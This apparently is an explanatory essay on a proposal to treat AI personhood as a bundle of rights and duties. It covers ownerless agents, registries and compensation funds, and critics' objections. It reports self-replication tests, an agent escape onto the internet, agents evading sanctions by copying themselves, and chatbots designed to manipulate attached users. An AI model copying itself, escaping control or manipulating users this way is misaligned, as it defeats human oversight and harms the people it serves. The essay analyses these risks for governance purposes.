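# The pragmatic view of AI personhood proposed by Leibo and colleagues

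## What does it mean to call personhood a bundle of obligations?

Personhood is the status of an entity that others treat as a holder of rights and responsibilities. Adults of sound mind hold it in its fullest form. They can own a house, sign a contract, sue a neighbour and go to prison. Lawyers call human beings natural persons. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties, including people, companies and states. Non-human legal persons are also called "juristic" or "artificial" persons. Philosophers also speak of moral persons, entities with a central place in ethics regardless of their legal status. They usually reserve the term for beings able to act on moral reasons, though the legal theorist Visa Kurki notes in *Legal Personhood* (2023) that some philosophers extend it to beings that can be wronged but cannot do wrong.

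Membership of these classes has changed over time. Under the common-law doctrine of coverture, a married woman's legal status largely merged into her husband's, and slave-holding societies treated some human beings as property. Artificial intelligence has raised the question of membership again because some AI systems, known as AI agents, now run for long periods, keep a memory and act on their own. They can make deals and do damage, and it is not obvious who is responsible for what they do.

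In October 2025, Joel Z. Leibo, Alexander Sasha Vezhnevets, William A. Cunningham and Stanley M. Bileschi of Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They propose asking which obligations it is useful to attach to which AI system in which context, instead of the more familiar question of what an AI system is. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* takes the familiar approach. It sets out necessary conditions for being a person (agency, self-awareness, and theory of mind, the ability to grasp what others believe and want) and finds the evidence on current language models inconclusive. Under the pragmatic view, a society could decide whether an AI agent may sign a contract without first settling whether it is self-aware. The view is pragmatist in the philosophical sense, since it judges an idea by its usefulness and not by whether it matches reality, and it rejects both consciousness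 and rationality as foundations for personhood.

Leibo and colleagues call personhood a bundle of obligations. The bundle includes an entity's responsibilities, which are what it owes others, and its rights, which are what others owe it. Rights count as obligations because a right held by one party is a duty for someone else.

### Bundles in fisheries and in law

The bundle model comes from the study of property. In *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (1992), the political economists Schlager and Ostrom complained that colleagues used "common property" for government property, community property and things nobody owned. They broke ownership into five rights. Access is the right to enter, and withdrawal is the right to take the product, such as fish. Management is the right to set rules for use, exclusion is the right to decide who gets in, and alienation is the right to sell or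 lease the management and exclusion rights.

People often hold some of these rights without the others. Salmon fishers in Alaska have permits to enter and catch, and may sell the permits, but the legislature and a commission decide how the fishery works. Cod fishers in Newfoundland run their own lottery for trap berths and admit only locals, but they cannot sell that authority. Lobster fishers in Ascension Bay, Mexico, can sell their patch of the bay outright. Similarly, someone may have a right to use a field without a right to sell it. Schlager and Ostrom also found that people who can manage a resource and exclude others, but cannot sell those rights, often invest for the long term as full owners do, so a partial bundle can be a good arrangement.

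Leibo and colleagues apply the analysis of property to persons. An AI agent could then have the right to make contracts but not to vote, or a duty to pay for damage but no protection against deletion. They note that the two differ in structure, since property needs both an owner and an asset that others can identify, while personhood needs only one identifiable party. The analogy also suggests that some rights and duties depend on others, which limits how they can be combined. Schlager and Ostrom point out that a right to take fish is useless without a right to reach the water. Similarly, a duty to pay compensation means little for an agent that can own nothing, so imposing that duty also requires giving the agent some form of property right.

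Kurki had already argued that legal personhood is a bundle. On what he calls the Orthodox View, anything that holds rights or duties, or can hold them, is a legal person. He objects that this fits badly with what lawyers believe about particular cases. Animal welfare laws give animals protections that look very much like rights, and enslaved people in the United States before the Civil War could appeal criminal convictions, yet lawyers typically classify neither as legal persons. Kurki therefore treats legal personhood as a cluster of "incidents". A typical person has most of them, but no single one is essential. The passive incidents, which infants have, include protection of life and body, the capacity to own property, immunity from being someone's property, and standing in court through a representative. Adults normally also have the active incidents, which are the power to run one's own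 legal affairs and liability for what one does. The borders are fuzzy, and someone can be neither a legal person nor property. A medieval outlaw, for example, had lost the rights of a person, but nobody could own him.

Raffael Fasel argues in *Shaving Ockham*, a review of Kurki's 2019 book on legal personhood, that a simpler test than Kurki's sorts the same cases. On Fasel's test, a legal person is whatever holds fundamental rights, as opposed to any right at all. The disagreement matters for AI because an agent with duties but no fundamental right would not be a person on this test. Kurki has a separate term, "legal subject", for anything with any right or duty, and entities with some of the smaller bundles that Leibo and colleagues have in mind would presumably be legal subjects but not persons in his terms. The disagreement is partly about words, but calling something a "person" leads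 people to expect the full set of rights and duties.

Kurki mostly analyses the law as it stands, while Leibo and colleagues add a greater variety of persons and more freedom to recombine the parts of the bundle. They expect many kinds of AI personhood to exist side by side, with different authorities conferring different bundles. One kind they sketch is a temporary entity that lacks the usual right to continue indefinitely and has a duty to delete itself under stated conditions. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, a chapter of the 2019 book, limits purely passive legal personhood, the kind an infant has, to AIs "of ultimate value", roughly those that matter for their own sake. Any other AI would have to earn its status by its capacity to act. Leibo and colleagues drop this restriction. If a family came to treat an AI imitation of a dead grandmother as an ancestor, Leibo and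 colleagues would regard that relationship as a possible ground for protecting the AI, whatever the value of the software in itself.

### The ship and the river

Much of the argument relies on two existing legal persons that are neither human beings nor companies. The first is the ship. A ship can do enormous harm, and its owner may be on another continent or hidden behind several companies. Maritime law therefore treats the ship itself as the defendant. A claimant with an unpaid bill or a lost cargo can have a court arrest the ship in port, and if nobody pays or puts up security, the court can sell it to meet the claim. The obligations here are ones the entity owes, since the ship itself is liable for the debt. This legal device is old, and *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against personhood for AI, notes that the legal scholar Christopher Stone counted ships, along with trusts, corporations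 and nation-states, among the law's inanimate right-holders.

The ship has very few of the features of a legal person on Kurki's list. It remains somebody's property and lacks most of the protections an infant has. Arresting it works because it is worth money and hard to hide, and an AI agent would need some equivalent of both for a similar measure to work.

New Zealand's Whanganui River illustrates obligations *to* an entity. The Whanganui iwi, a Māori tribe, had fought for over 160 years for recognition of their river, a member of parliament told the public broadcaster RNZ (2017). The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* made the river a legal person under the name Te Awa Tupua. According to *Fluid Personality* (Collins and Esterling, 2019), the Act was the first in the world to declare a river a legal person, and it enables the river to sue those who harm it.

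A river cannot act for itself, so the Act creates an office of two people, Te Pou Tupua, to be its "human face". The iwi with interests in the river nominate one member and the Crown the other. They must act in the river's interests, and the office takes responsibility for the river's liabilities, although the members are not personally liable for what they do in good faith. Section 14 gives Te Awa Tupua all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person, but section 16 limits this bundle by preserving existing private property rights in the river and creating no rights in the water, unless the Act expressly provides otherwise. It has liabilities on paper, so this is not a pure case of rights without responsibilities. The river most resembles Kurki's infant, whose representative handles everything.

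The ship became a person because claimants needed a defendant within reach, and the river became one to end a long dispute between the Crown and the iwi. Consciousness was irrelevant in both cases. A court that arrests a ship does not ask whether the ship meant to cause the collision, and the answer would not change who gets paid. Nobody had to show that the river could suffer or reason about a proposed dam.

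However, the river fits the pragmatic view less neatly than the ship does. Section 12 of the Act describes it as "an indivisible and living whole" with metaphysical as well as physical elements, and the Act records the Whanganui saying "I am the River and the River is me". Beliefs about what the river is drove the claim for generations. The settlement still gives Leibo and colleagues narrower support, because it shows that two parties can agree on what they owe an entity, and write it into law, without first agreeing on what the entity is.

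### How norms make persons

Most statuses arise less visibly than those conferred by an Act of Parliament. To explain how, Leibo and colleagues draw on their earlier work. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two pictures of a person. In one, a person is a rational user of language, a standard that machines now arguably meet. In the other, a person is a participant in a community, and who counts as one depends partly on who is doing the recognising. The paper adopts the second picture and tries to explain what holds a community together.

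Their explanation starts from conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that people reproduce because others have done so before. Saying "hello" on the telephone is one; another word would do as well. The definition has a formal version. Suppose that an actor with memory *m*, in situation *o*, tends to respond with *a*. Now edit the memory so that everyone in it who responded with *a* responded with something different, *a′*, and call the edited memory *m′*. In simplified notation, the actor is sensitive to convention if

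*p*(*a* | *o*, *m′*) < *p*(*a* | *o*, *m*) and *p*(*a* | *o*, *m′*) < *p*(*a′* | *o*, *m′*).

The old response becomes less likely than before, and less likely than the new one. If you replace every "hello" the actor remembers with "duck duck duck", the actor will start greeting people that way.

Conventions need sanctions to stop people from doing what they would rather do. In the 2024 theory, a sanction is any word or act that conveys social approval or disapproval. The penalties that matter for personhood range from a glare to the seizure of assets. An actor is sensitive to sanctions if they make it more or less likely to repeat what it did. When many actors are sensitive to both conventions and sanctions, sanctioning may itself become conventional. For example, people glare at queue-jumpers because that is what people do. Once such a pattern of sanctioning extends across much of society,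 the behaviour it supports is a norm. Bystanders can help maintain a norm even if it governs a role they will never occupy. Software can in principle satisfy these definitions because they refer only to memory, behaviour and response to signals, not to experience or feeling.

The 2025 paper moves from norms to status by defining a person as an entity that it is appropriate for strangers to regard as having certain rights and responsibilities. Others may sanction the entity if it fails in a responsibility, and may sanction anyone who violates its rights. The definition specifies strangers because friends can settle between themselves how to treat each other. A man who thinks of his chatbot as a friend has decided something about how he will treat it, but only the wider community can make it a person.

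In Leibo and colleagues' view, explicit norms create legal persons and implicit norms create moral persons. Explicit norms, above all laws, are those people can state as rules. People recognise a breach of an implicit norm, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, without being able to state the rule precisely. A legislature can change the law on purpose because the law contains what the philosopher H. L. A. Hart called secondary rules, which settle, among other things, who may make new rules and how. Nobody can repeal an implicit norm, and most change slowly. Some collapse quickly once enough people shift, as happened with smoking in public places, where much of the change came from informal disapproval well before comprehensive bans. A legislature could therefore vote to make an AI system a legal person while most people go on treating it as a tool, or the system could win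 wide moral recognition while the law still classes it as property.

The mapping simplifies the theory behind it. The 2024 glossary also counts proverbs as explicit norms, and proverbs don't give anyone standing in court, so an explicit norm is not enough to make a legal person. "Moral person" also has a different meaning here. Philosophers ordinarily call an entity a moral person because of what it can do or undergo, whereas here it is one because a community tacitly treats it as one.

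### Finding the person

Leibo and colleagues call the bundle *addressable* because a sanction needs an identifiable target. An addressable entity has a stable identity through which others can find it, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations. Biology and society give humans such an identity, since fingerprints, a face and a circle of acquaintances are hard to exchange for new ones. A company has no face, so the law gives it a registered name, an official address and directors who can receive a claim. The Act that made the river a person also made it addressable by establishing a two-member office.

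An AI agent has no fixed address for its obligations unless someone builds one. It may be able to copy itself and get new credentials for the copy, much as the directors of an indebted firm sometimes close it and reopen under another name. The right address also depends on who is dealing with the agent. For someone attached to a companion chatbot, the person is the model and the history of their conversations. A court would need to reach the whole running system, including its money and its registration.

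This is also why the paper concerns persistent agents and leaves aside base models, the large trained networks on which agents run. Base models are expensive to train and come from a small number of identifiable developers, so a regulator already knows whom to approach. One model may also run thousands of agents with different memories, tools and tasks, so penalizing the model for one agent's conduct would affect them all. Leibo and colleagues direct their proposals at what distinguishes each agent, which is its interaction history, data, tools and connecting code. They make the large assumption that developers keep the base models in order. An agent is also not fully separable from its base model. A newer model can respond quite differently to the same conversation history, and some users of companion chatbots have experienced the retirement of an old model as something like a death. If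 a developer replaced an agent's base model, the agent would keep its name, registration and debts, but might no longer behave as it did when it incurred those debts.

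## How would an AI agent with no owner be held responsible?

Leibo and colleagues base much of their case on one imagined agent. Its owner designs it to earn enough money to pay for its own servers. The owner dies, the agent keeps running, and years later it causes harm, perhaps by manipulating a market or disrupting a supply chain. The victims have nobody to claim their losses from. They cannot sue the agent either, because, as Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, AI systems do not currently count as legal actors that can hold rights and duties.

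### When there is nobody to sue

An AI agent with no owner can create a responsibility gap, in which the agent causes harm and no person or company can properly be held responsible. Ordinary machines rarely create this problem. A driver is responsible for a car that works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if the brakes fail because the factory installed them badly. But an autonomous agent may have no operator, and the closest thing it has to a manufacturer may be a scattered group of programmers who contributed open-source code and knew nothing about the business the agent ended up in.

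The imagined case is hard because the agent has no owner, but the gap in responsibility is narrower when someone is known to have deployed the agent. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) recount in *Law at the Speed of AI*, a proposal for registering AI agents. They add that courts ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would come about. An agent's unpredictability is therefore a weak excuse for whoever deployed it.

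Leibo and colleagues think that requiring every agent to have a responsible owner or guardian would not be enough. An owner holds the agent as property, may sell, alter or destroy it, and answers for it in court. But the owner can take the profits and then argue, when something goes wrong, that nobody controlled or foresaw the particular decision. A guardian must act for the agent's benefit, as directors must act for their company, so guardianship already treats the agent as a limited person. Both owners and guardians can disappear, leaving an "orphan" AI.

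A legislature could deal with the evasive owner by imposing strict liability, which applies whether or not the owner was at fault. This requires no new kind of legal person, but Blycha and colleagues warn that it could discourage people from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage and insure the risk. They also report an argument by the legal scholar Noam Kolt that existing rules create a bad incentive. If liability depends on how closely a principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) controls the agent, an operator can escape liability by controlling it less.

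Agents with no owner are a better argument for personhood, although an owner's death alone seldom creates one. Property normally passes to heirs, or to the state if there are none, and a profitable agent would too. In practice, an agent ends up without an owner because the heirs don't know it exists, or because its owner hid behind shell companies or a decentralised network from the start. Leibo and colleagues expect such cases to be common, and much of their argument depends on that prediction.

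They also point out that an ownerless agent need not be fraudulent. People might trust an agent to settle a certain kind of dispute, and it could remain useful long after its owner's death, until changes in the agent or the world made it harmful. If payments or supplies had come to depend on it, a regulator would face a problem similar to a bank that is too big to fail, except that the agent would have no managers to contact.

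### Permits and funds

Leibo and colleagues propose penalizing the agent itself. An agent would have to register before doing business, and a court could seize its registered title, which represents its right to operate. As with an arrested ship, the claimant would not need to find an owner. Authorities could also cut the agent off from communication networks, or require it to use a bank account that deactivates when empty. Revoking the title would stop a dangerous agent from operating, while an agent could learn from a milder penalty. Leibo and colleagues cite Ostrom's finding that institutions managing shared resources tend to do better when their penalties vary in severity.

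Revoking an agent's permit does not compensate its victims. A court can sell an arrested ship, but a title tied to one agent would have few buyers, especially since Leibo and colleagues suggest making agents' identities non-transferable so that nobody can trade in identities with clean records. Compensation needs a separate source of money, and for this they borrow an idea from Roman law. A Roman slave-owner could give a slave a fund, the *peculium*, to trade with, and the value of the fund capped the owner's liability. A "digital peculium" would be capital or insurance that an agent must register to cover the damage it might do. Leibo and colleagues introduce the idea for agents with owners, but when an agent has no owner, the fund might be the only money available to compensate victims.

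A registered fund can compensate victims only up to its balance. Suppose an agent has a fund of $100,000. If it causes a loss of $60,000, the fund pays the victim in full. If it instead causes a loss of $250,000, the fund pays $100,000 and leaves $150,000 unpaid. If it causes the smaller loss and then the larger one, and nobody tops up the fund in between, the second victim receives only $40,000 and is left $210,000 short. When the agent has an owner, this cap protects the owner at the victim's expense. The victim of an agent with no owner has nobody to pursue for the rest.

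A regulator could require a larger fund or insurance, but this would exclude agents that cannot afford it. Blycha and colleagues describe a scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach with three levels of registration, the highest of which would require a surety bond, a guarantee of payment. For any of these measures, someone must estimate in advance how much harm an agent could do, which is difficult when the agent can change its line of business.

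Property might also change how an agent behaves. Leibo and colleagues cite a game-theoretic argument by Salib and Goldstein (2024) that an AI with no property has nothing to lose, so threatening to fine it is pointless. If the law lets it own things, it has something a court can take away, and the threat can deter it as it deters people and companies. A simple formula illustrates the logic. Let *g* be what the agent would gain from an offence, *p* the probability of detection, and *a* the assets it would then forfeit. The penalty deters the agent if

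*p* × *a* > *g*.

When *a* is zero, no profitable offence is deterred. With the hypothetical $100,000 fund and a 50% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $50,000, which outweighs a gain of $30,000. If the chance of detection falls to 20%, the expected penalty is $20,000, which is too small to deter the offence.

The formula assumes that the prospect of losing money affects the agent's behaviour. Ship arrest doesn't need that assumption because it puts pressure on the shipowner, who wants the ship back. An orphan has no owner to pressure. If the prospect of losing money doesn't affect the agent's own decisions, seizing the fund still compensates victims and revoking the title still restrains the agent, but the deterrence argument for giving it property fails.

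All of these measures are weaker because an agent can carry on as a copy under new credentials. The copy could not take money locked in escrow, which is a reason to prefer a locked fund to an ordinary account, but it would keep the skills and memory that had earned the money. Blycha and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which an openly available model spread to every machine in an eight-machine network in four of five trials. The testers had made the machines trivially easy to break into, so the result is better evidence of the model's ability to copy itself than of its ability to hack. Each generation passed notes to the next, and the success rate for getting a model running on new hardware rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% in later generations.

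### The same offence under two designs

Leibo and colleagues sketch two systems that would make it harder for an agent to abandon its identity. In the individualist design, each agent has its own permanent identifier, which is linked to a human operator if there is one and backed by money the agent forfeits if it commits an offence. In the relational design, an agent's identity comes from its roles in a particular organisation, with a particular supervisor and colleagues, and it cannot legally trade outside those relationships.

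Suppose a purchasing agent places false orders that cost a supplier $60,000. Under the individualist design, the registrar revokes the agent's title, the supplier is paid from the money the agent forfeits, and the offence is recorded in a registry. The companies that provide base models check the registry and refuse to serve the agent. Other agents also refuse to deal with it because they risk sanctions if they do. Leibo and colleagues compare its position to that of a medieval outlaw. Similar agents that did nothing wrong carry on as before. A copy that kept the old agent's memory would not count as a new agent, because a new agent must start from default settings with its own cryptographic keys. If the agent's operator were known, they might be barred from creating new agents or allowed to create them only on probation.

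Under the relational design, investigators would also ask who should have prevented the false orders. The purchasing agent would still face the heaviest penalty, but its supervisor might lose some of its capacity or be monitored more closely. Colleagues that had failed in a duty to watch the purchasing agent could be put on collective probation, and the organisation's reputation would suffer. A copy would inherit its creator's bad reputation and would need a supervisor, an organisation and colleagues willing to risk punishment for its future conduct.

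The relational design looks stronger against copying, because new credentials are of little use without sponsors. It also gives supervisors a reason to step in early. However, it can penalize agents for what a colleague did, and closer monitoring would not get the supplier paid, so the design would still need a fund. It also fits the original hard case poorly, because an agent that has outlived its owner may have no supervisor. If its supervisors are ownerless agents too, the chain of responsibility may never reach a human or a company. The individualist design can register an agent on its own. Both designs use base model providers as gatekeepers, so an agent running an openly available model on its own hardware could avoid those checks.

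Leibo and colleagues also suggest three forms of legal status that such agents could hold:

| Proposed status | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Chartered Autonomous Entity | Perpetuity (continuing indefinitely), property, contract | Keeping to its mandate, transparency, avoiding systemic harm, maintaining itself |
| Flexible Autonomous Entity | Perpetuity, property, contract | Transparency, avoiding systemic harm, maintaining itself |
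| Temporary Autonomous Entity | Property, contract | Those of a Chartered or Flexible entity, plus deleting itself under specified conditions |

These sketches leave gaps. None of the lists includes a duty to hold a fund or pay compensation, although the hard case is about unpaid victims. The right to perpetuity also conflicts with a revocable permit, since an agent that pays for its servers by trading will not last long once a registrar stops it from trading. The temporary form could prevent the hard case. If an agent had to delete itself after, say, six months without contact from a responsible person, it would not still be running years after its owner's death.

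### Companies run by AI

Company law can let an AI-run business own property, make contracts and be sued without making the AI a person. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, cites Leibo and colleagues on escaped and orphan AI and proposes a pair of companies. An AI system runs the operating company from day to day, and that company signs the contracts and owns the assets. A holding company, controlled by a human, owns and directs the operating company, bears ultimate liability, and can veto its decisions or shut it down.

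The operating company would publish quarterly reports and undergo annual audits, and a serious breach, such as a violation of criminal law, would immediately suspend the AI's control. Half of the company's net profits would go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including advocacy for the possible recognition of artificial entities. A pilot using a company in Cyprus is in development. Leibo and colleagues want flexible forms of personhood that preserve human political power, while Brensing wants such arrangements to provide a basis for cooperation between humans and AI systems.

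Brensing anticipates the objection that owners would use the structure to escape liability, and replies that the holding company remains liable and that courts can look behind a company set up to evade legal obligations. But a holding company normally has limited liability too, so it can pay claims only from what it owns, and a claimant would have to establish grounds for pursuing the person behind it. The structure also depends on a human being in charge of the holding company, although Brensing argues that rules requiring an identifiable human principal cannot work in the hard case, where no human was meaningfully involved. It is still an improvement on private ownership, because a company survives the death of its shareholder and leaves public records that heirs and creditors can use to find out where to look.

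According to Brensing, Bayern argued in 2016 that an autonomous system could in theory set up a limited liability company with no human in it under US law, because the formation rules do not explicitly require one. LoPucki replied in 2017 that such companies would help people evade responsibility and engage in illicit activity, and called for reforms to prevent them.

Argentina's government has tried to legislate for something close to this. In May 2026, President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill to create a new category of company for businesses operated by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Human shareholders would be optional. But Stanciuc's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that even the most autonomous version needed a human legal representative for acts requiring a person's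 signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. That guarantee might not cover a debt incurred years later.

In August the government retreated further: companies run by AI would have to name a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). The proposal was still a bill in late September, when experts warned the news agency EFE of a "laboratory of artificial impunity", according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). Political pressure in Argentina has thus moved the proposal towards the human proxy that Leibo and colleagues consider insufficient.

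### Shutting ownerless agents out

Blycha and colleagues would bar ownerless agents from doing business. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) ties every registered agent to an identified person or company, and does not register an agent whose ownership is ambiguous. Machine-readable legal documents set out what the agent may do, and software checks each proposed act against them, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a human. If a registered agent later loses its principal, its credential expires or it misses a required check-in, and every participating business then refuses to deal with it.

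In the hard case, the dead owner's agent would lose its credential and could no longer trade with participating businesses or buy server time from them, so it might well stop running before it did any harm. If it caused harm before the credential expired, the register would identify the owner and the victim could try to claim against the estate. Neither outcome requires making the agent a person. For agents that stay within such a system, AULA therefore removes most of the need for personhood by preventing the responsibility gap.

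AULA deals less well with a useful agent that has no owner. It would cut off a trusted dispute-settling agent just as it would a fraudulent one, and if important services depended on the agent, cutting it off could itself do damage. Someone could take the agent over and register as its new principal. If nobody will, a society that wants to keep it running has a reason to consider something like a Chartered Autonomous Entity. Blycha and colleagues' system could attach obligations to the agent itself if the law came to recognise it as a person, but they take no position on whether the law should.

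Agents that never register are a problem for either approach. Blycha and colleagues accept that people with the means and the motive can run agents outside AULA, and that AULA cannot stop an openly available model from spreading to outside hardware. When registered businesses refuse to deal with such an agent, it can obtain less, and these refusals have more effect as more agents register. Simulations comparing the harm agents cause with and without AULA are under way, but there are no quantitative results yet. Victims who have no contract with any participant have to rely on ordinary liability law.

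Personhood would add little control over agents with no owner. The scheme that Leibo and colleagues propose depends on registration, and a judgment against an unregistered agent achieves nothing until someone finds an account or a machine to seize. Some legal systems already let courts proceed against property whose owner is unknown, so the seizure may not require treating the agent as a person.

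## What harm could come from treating AI systems as persons?

An ownerless agent is hard to deal with because the law does not treat it as a person. Companion chatbots raise the opposite problem, because many users already treat them as persons and the companies that design them can profit from it. Leibo and colleagues think some of this treatment is likely to be harmful but expect it to happen anyway.

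### Designing for attachment

A "dark pattern" is an interface that exploits psychological biases to steer people into harmful actions they would not otherwise take. A familiar example is a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. In a companion chatbot, a dark pattern exploits the habits people rely on in friendship.

Memory is a large part of what can make a user feel that she owes a chatbot something. A chatbot that remembers her birthday and the names of her children appears to be keeping up its side of a friendship, and friends expect to return what they receive. Leibo and colleagues cite a two-month study by Ligthart and colleagues, who found that companion robots engaged children more when the robots had a lasting memory. A stable personality adds to the effect, because users sometimes stop seeing a chatbot as an individual once its character shifts between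 conversations. Apparent weakness adds to it too, because users may respond to a chatbot that claims to need rest with the care they would give a child. The designer decides what the chatbot asks of a user who feels indebted to it, and might have it plead with her not to cancel her subscription.

Developers choose these features and have commercial reasons to add more. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and celebrities, advertises their human likeness, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*. The amount of harm is uncertain. Some researchers have found that AI companions reduce loneliness, and Leibo and colleagues concede that rigorous long-term studies are missing. But they think the promise of relief from loneliness is part of the danger, because lonely people can be easier to manipulate.

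Fraudsters can use AI to impersonate others without building a relationship with the victim. A fraudster can clone someone's voice from a short recording and call that person's mother about a made-up emergency. A chatbot can imitate a bank long enough to obtain a password, and a bot farm can run thousands of fake profiles to make a candidate look popular. These frauds exploit rules of thumb that usually serve people well, such as trusting a relative's voice. Telling people they are dealing with an AI would defeat many such frauds, but it would help users of companion chatbots much less, because they already know.

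### Selling proof of humanity

Treating AI systems as persons might lower the standing of humans. An AI assistant could start by managing someone's calendar, then handle her emails and eventually suggest her goals, until she only approves its plans. Leibo and colleagues also describe a market in which poor people sell proof of their humanity to AI agents.

The market could arise because cloned voices and faked videos make it valuable to prove that you are a particular human. Banking apps already check a customer's biometrics and location, and may refuse someone who seems to pay from two distant countries in quick succession. Agents would want such proof too, because an agent that had lost its registration could use a human's credential to keep trading. A wealthy agent could afford to buy one from somebody who needed the money.

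Selling credentials could also harm people who never sold theirs. Others might come to suspect any poor person of having sold their credentials or being about to. If checks became slow and expensive, people might rely on those they knew in person, such as old schoolmates, and a small closed elite could become the only people everyone accepted as genuine. Leibo and colleagues see a threat to dignity even when no one sells their credentials. A biometric scan establishes that someone is a unique human being, but treating that person with dignity requires knowing much more about them.

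Leibo and colleagues propose making credentials non-transferable. This would stop an outright sale, but a person could keep the credential and rent out its use, for example by scanning an eye whenever an agent needed approval. Catching this would probably take more checks, and a life full of checks is part of what they fear. Their own plan for accountability also adds to the problem, because the more strictly a registry controls agents, the more a human credential is worth to an agent that the registry has removed.

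### When people disagree about an AI

US soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq gave names and battlefield promotions to the Packbot robots in their units. They risked their lives to protect the robots and mourned those they lost, although they knew that a Packbot cannot suffer. Leibo and colleagues take the example from the philosopher David Gunkel, who suggests that the soldiers were protecting the social world they had built around the robot. Abandoning the unit's mascot would have reflected badly on them as soldiers. Kant gave a similar reason for treating animals well. He thought that people owe animals nothing directly, but someone who is cruel to animals may become cruel to people.

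The soldiers' behaviour suggests that attachment does not depend on believing that a machine has feelings, so insisting that it has none may not weaken the attachment. Their behaviour is weaker evidence of conflict, because soldiers in the same unit seem to have felt much the same way about their robot. Retired companion models are a better example. On the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, many members describe romances with personas built up over long conversations. Because a new model can change a persona, members want companies to keep old models running indefinitely. Leibo and colleagues point out that users could easily present this demand as a welfare right for the persona. A company that wants to reuse its servers would resist, and so would people who think the persona is just software.

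They call such conflict a negative externality, a harm to people other than those who profit. The developer gains from a more lovable product, while families, firms and courts have to deal with the quarrels. They therefore advise policymakers to aim to reduce human conflict, "not the putative feelings of artifacts". If settling a dispute requires some protection for an AI, the protection should come with limits on manipulation, and policymakers should check whether it reduces conflict. Suppose a legislature required companies to keep old companion models running. That rule alone would reward whichever company had made its users most dependent, so a legislature following this advice might also forbid personas that beg users not to leave.

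Reducing conflict is an awkward goal, though, because a regulator can achieve it by giving in to whichever side is louder, and a company with millions of emotionally attached customers has helped make one side very loud.

### Can a small bundle stay small?

Another worry is that a few limited legal rights for AI could grow into many. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that almost any rights for AI would start a slide towards human disempowerment. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. They oppose AI personhood in general. They reject the human kind because they tie it to consciousness, and they reject the kind a company has, which is closer to what Leibo and colleagues propose, because of the consequences they expect.

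People sympathise with an AI more readily than with a company, and an AI can argue for its own rights. Hoel (2026) argues in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that once AIs have some rights, some of them will use those rights to gain more, whether or not they deserve them. AIs are also easy to copy, so if each copy had a vote, a company could outvote a town of 10,000 people by running 10,001 agents.

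An AI that ran a company with no human in charge could use many of the rights of persons at once. Companies have acquired these rights over several centuries, and in the United States they can spend money to influence elections. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a business entity run entirely by an AI agent, and Hoel warns that such proposals could start the slide in 2027.

They recommend that natural persons control AI systems, that AIs be registered, and that courts be able to read an AI's decisions. Leibo and colleagues also want registration and transparency, so the main disagreement is over whether a human must always be in control. Another recommendation is "qualiaphobic" AI, which Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, defines as neural networks designed to be hostile to theories of consciousness. A designer could move a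 network closer to a system that only a behaviourist theory could count as conscious, or fragment any experience it might have. This would make it easier to deny AIs rights consistently. It might not reduce public sympathy much, since soldiers have mourned robots they knew could not feel.

Leibo and colleagues anticipated the general objection that any recognition of AI systems as persons must lead to full equality with humans, which they describe as a fear of opening Pandora's box. In their view, this objection depends on assuming a single source of legitimacy, whereas they expect many overlapping authorities. One might let an agent make contracts and another might let it manage a trust, without either giving it a vote. They argue that the "plasticity" of the bundle of rights and responsibilities that makes up personhood "is precisely what prevents its misuse."

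If the bundle of rights and responsibilities that makes up an AI's personhood is easy to reduce, it is also easy to enlarge. Having many authorities may not prevent this if they compete. Shipowners often register their ships in countries with lenient rules, and an AI agent's backers could likewise look for the registry with the most generous terms.

The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* separates the "thin" personhood of companies and rivers, which lets them own property, make contracts and sue, from the "thick" personhood of citizens, which adds rights such as voting and free speech. Companies still cannot vote in national elections, so a bundle of rights can remain partial for a very long time. But American companies already spend money on elections, which takes them some way past thin personhood.

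Some of the evidence about norms that Leibo and colleagues cite also supports the critics. Researchers who compared US states that legalised gay marriage at different times found that legalisation itself changed attitudes. In experiments by Centola and colleagues, a minority that passed a certain size could sometimes win a whole group over to its convention. A law that let agents make contracts might similarly lead people to think that agents deserve more, and users who love their AI companions would already form a minority that might persuade others. This expansion is not inevitable, but legislators who want a bundle to stay small would need to write down its limits and make them hard to change, rather than rely on its flexibility.

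### Rights and the off-switch

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and later head of Microsoft AI, worries more about control. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he argues that an AI which believes it has rights may be impossible to control. He criticises Anthropic for training its Claude models on a document that calls their moral status uncertain. He argues that the models then express the same uncertainty, which people mistake for evidence of an inner life. He also describes an incident in which about 1,200 agents, told to maximise their score on a benchmark, built a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and broke out onto the internet. He asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that humans had wrongly imprisoned them.

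The incident is good evidence that agents can escape control, but these agents did so without rights, and Suleyman does not suggest that they thought they had any. The idea that such a belief would have made them harder to stop remains a guess. He also objects mainly to what developers teach a model to believe about itself. A state could give an agent a registered title and a compensation fund without anyone training it to think it has feelings.

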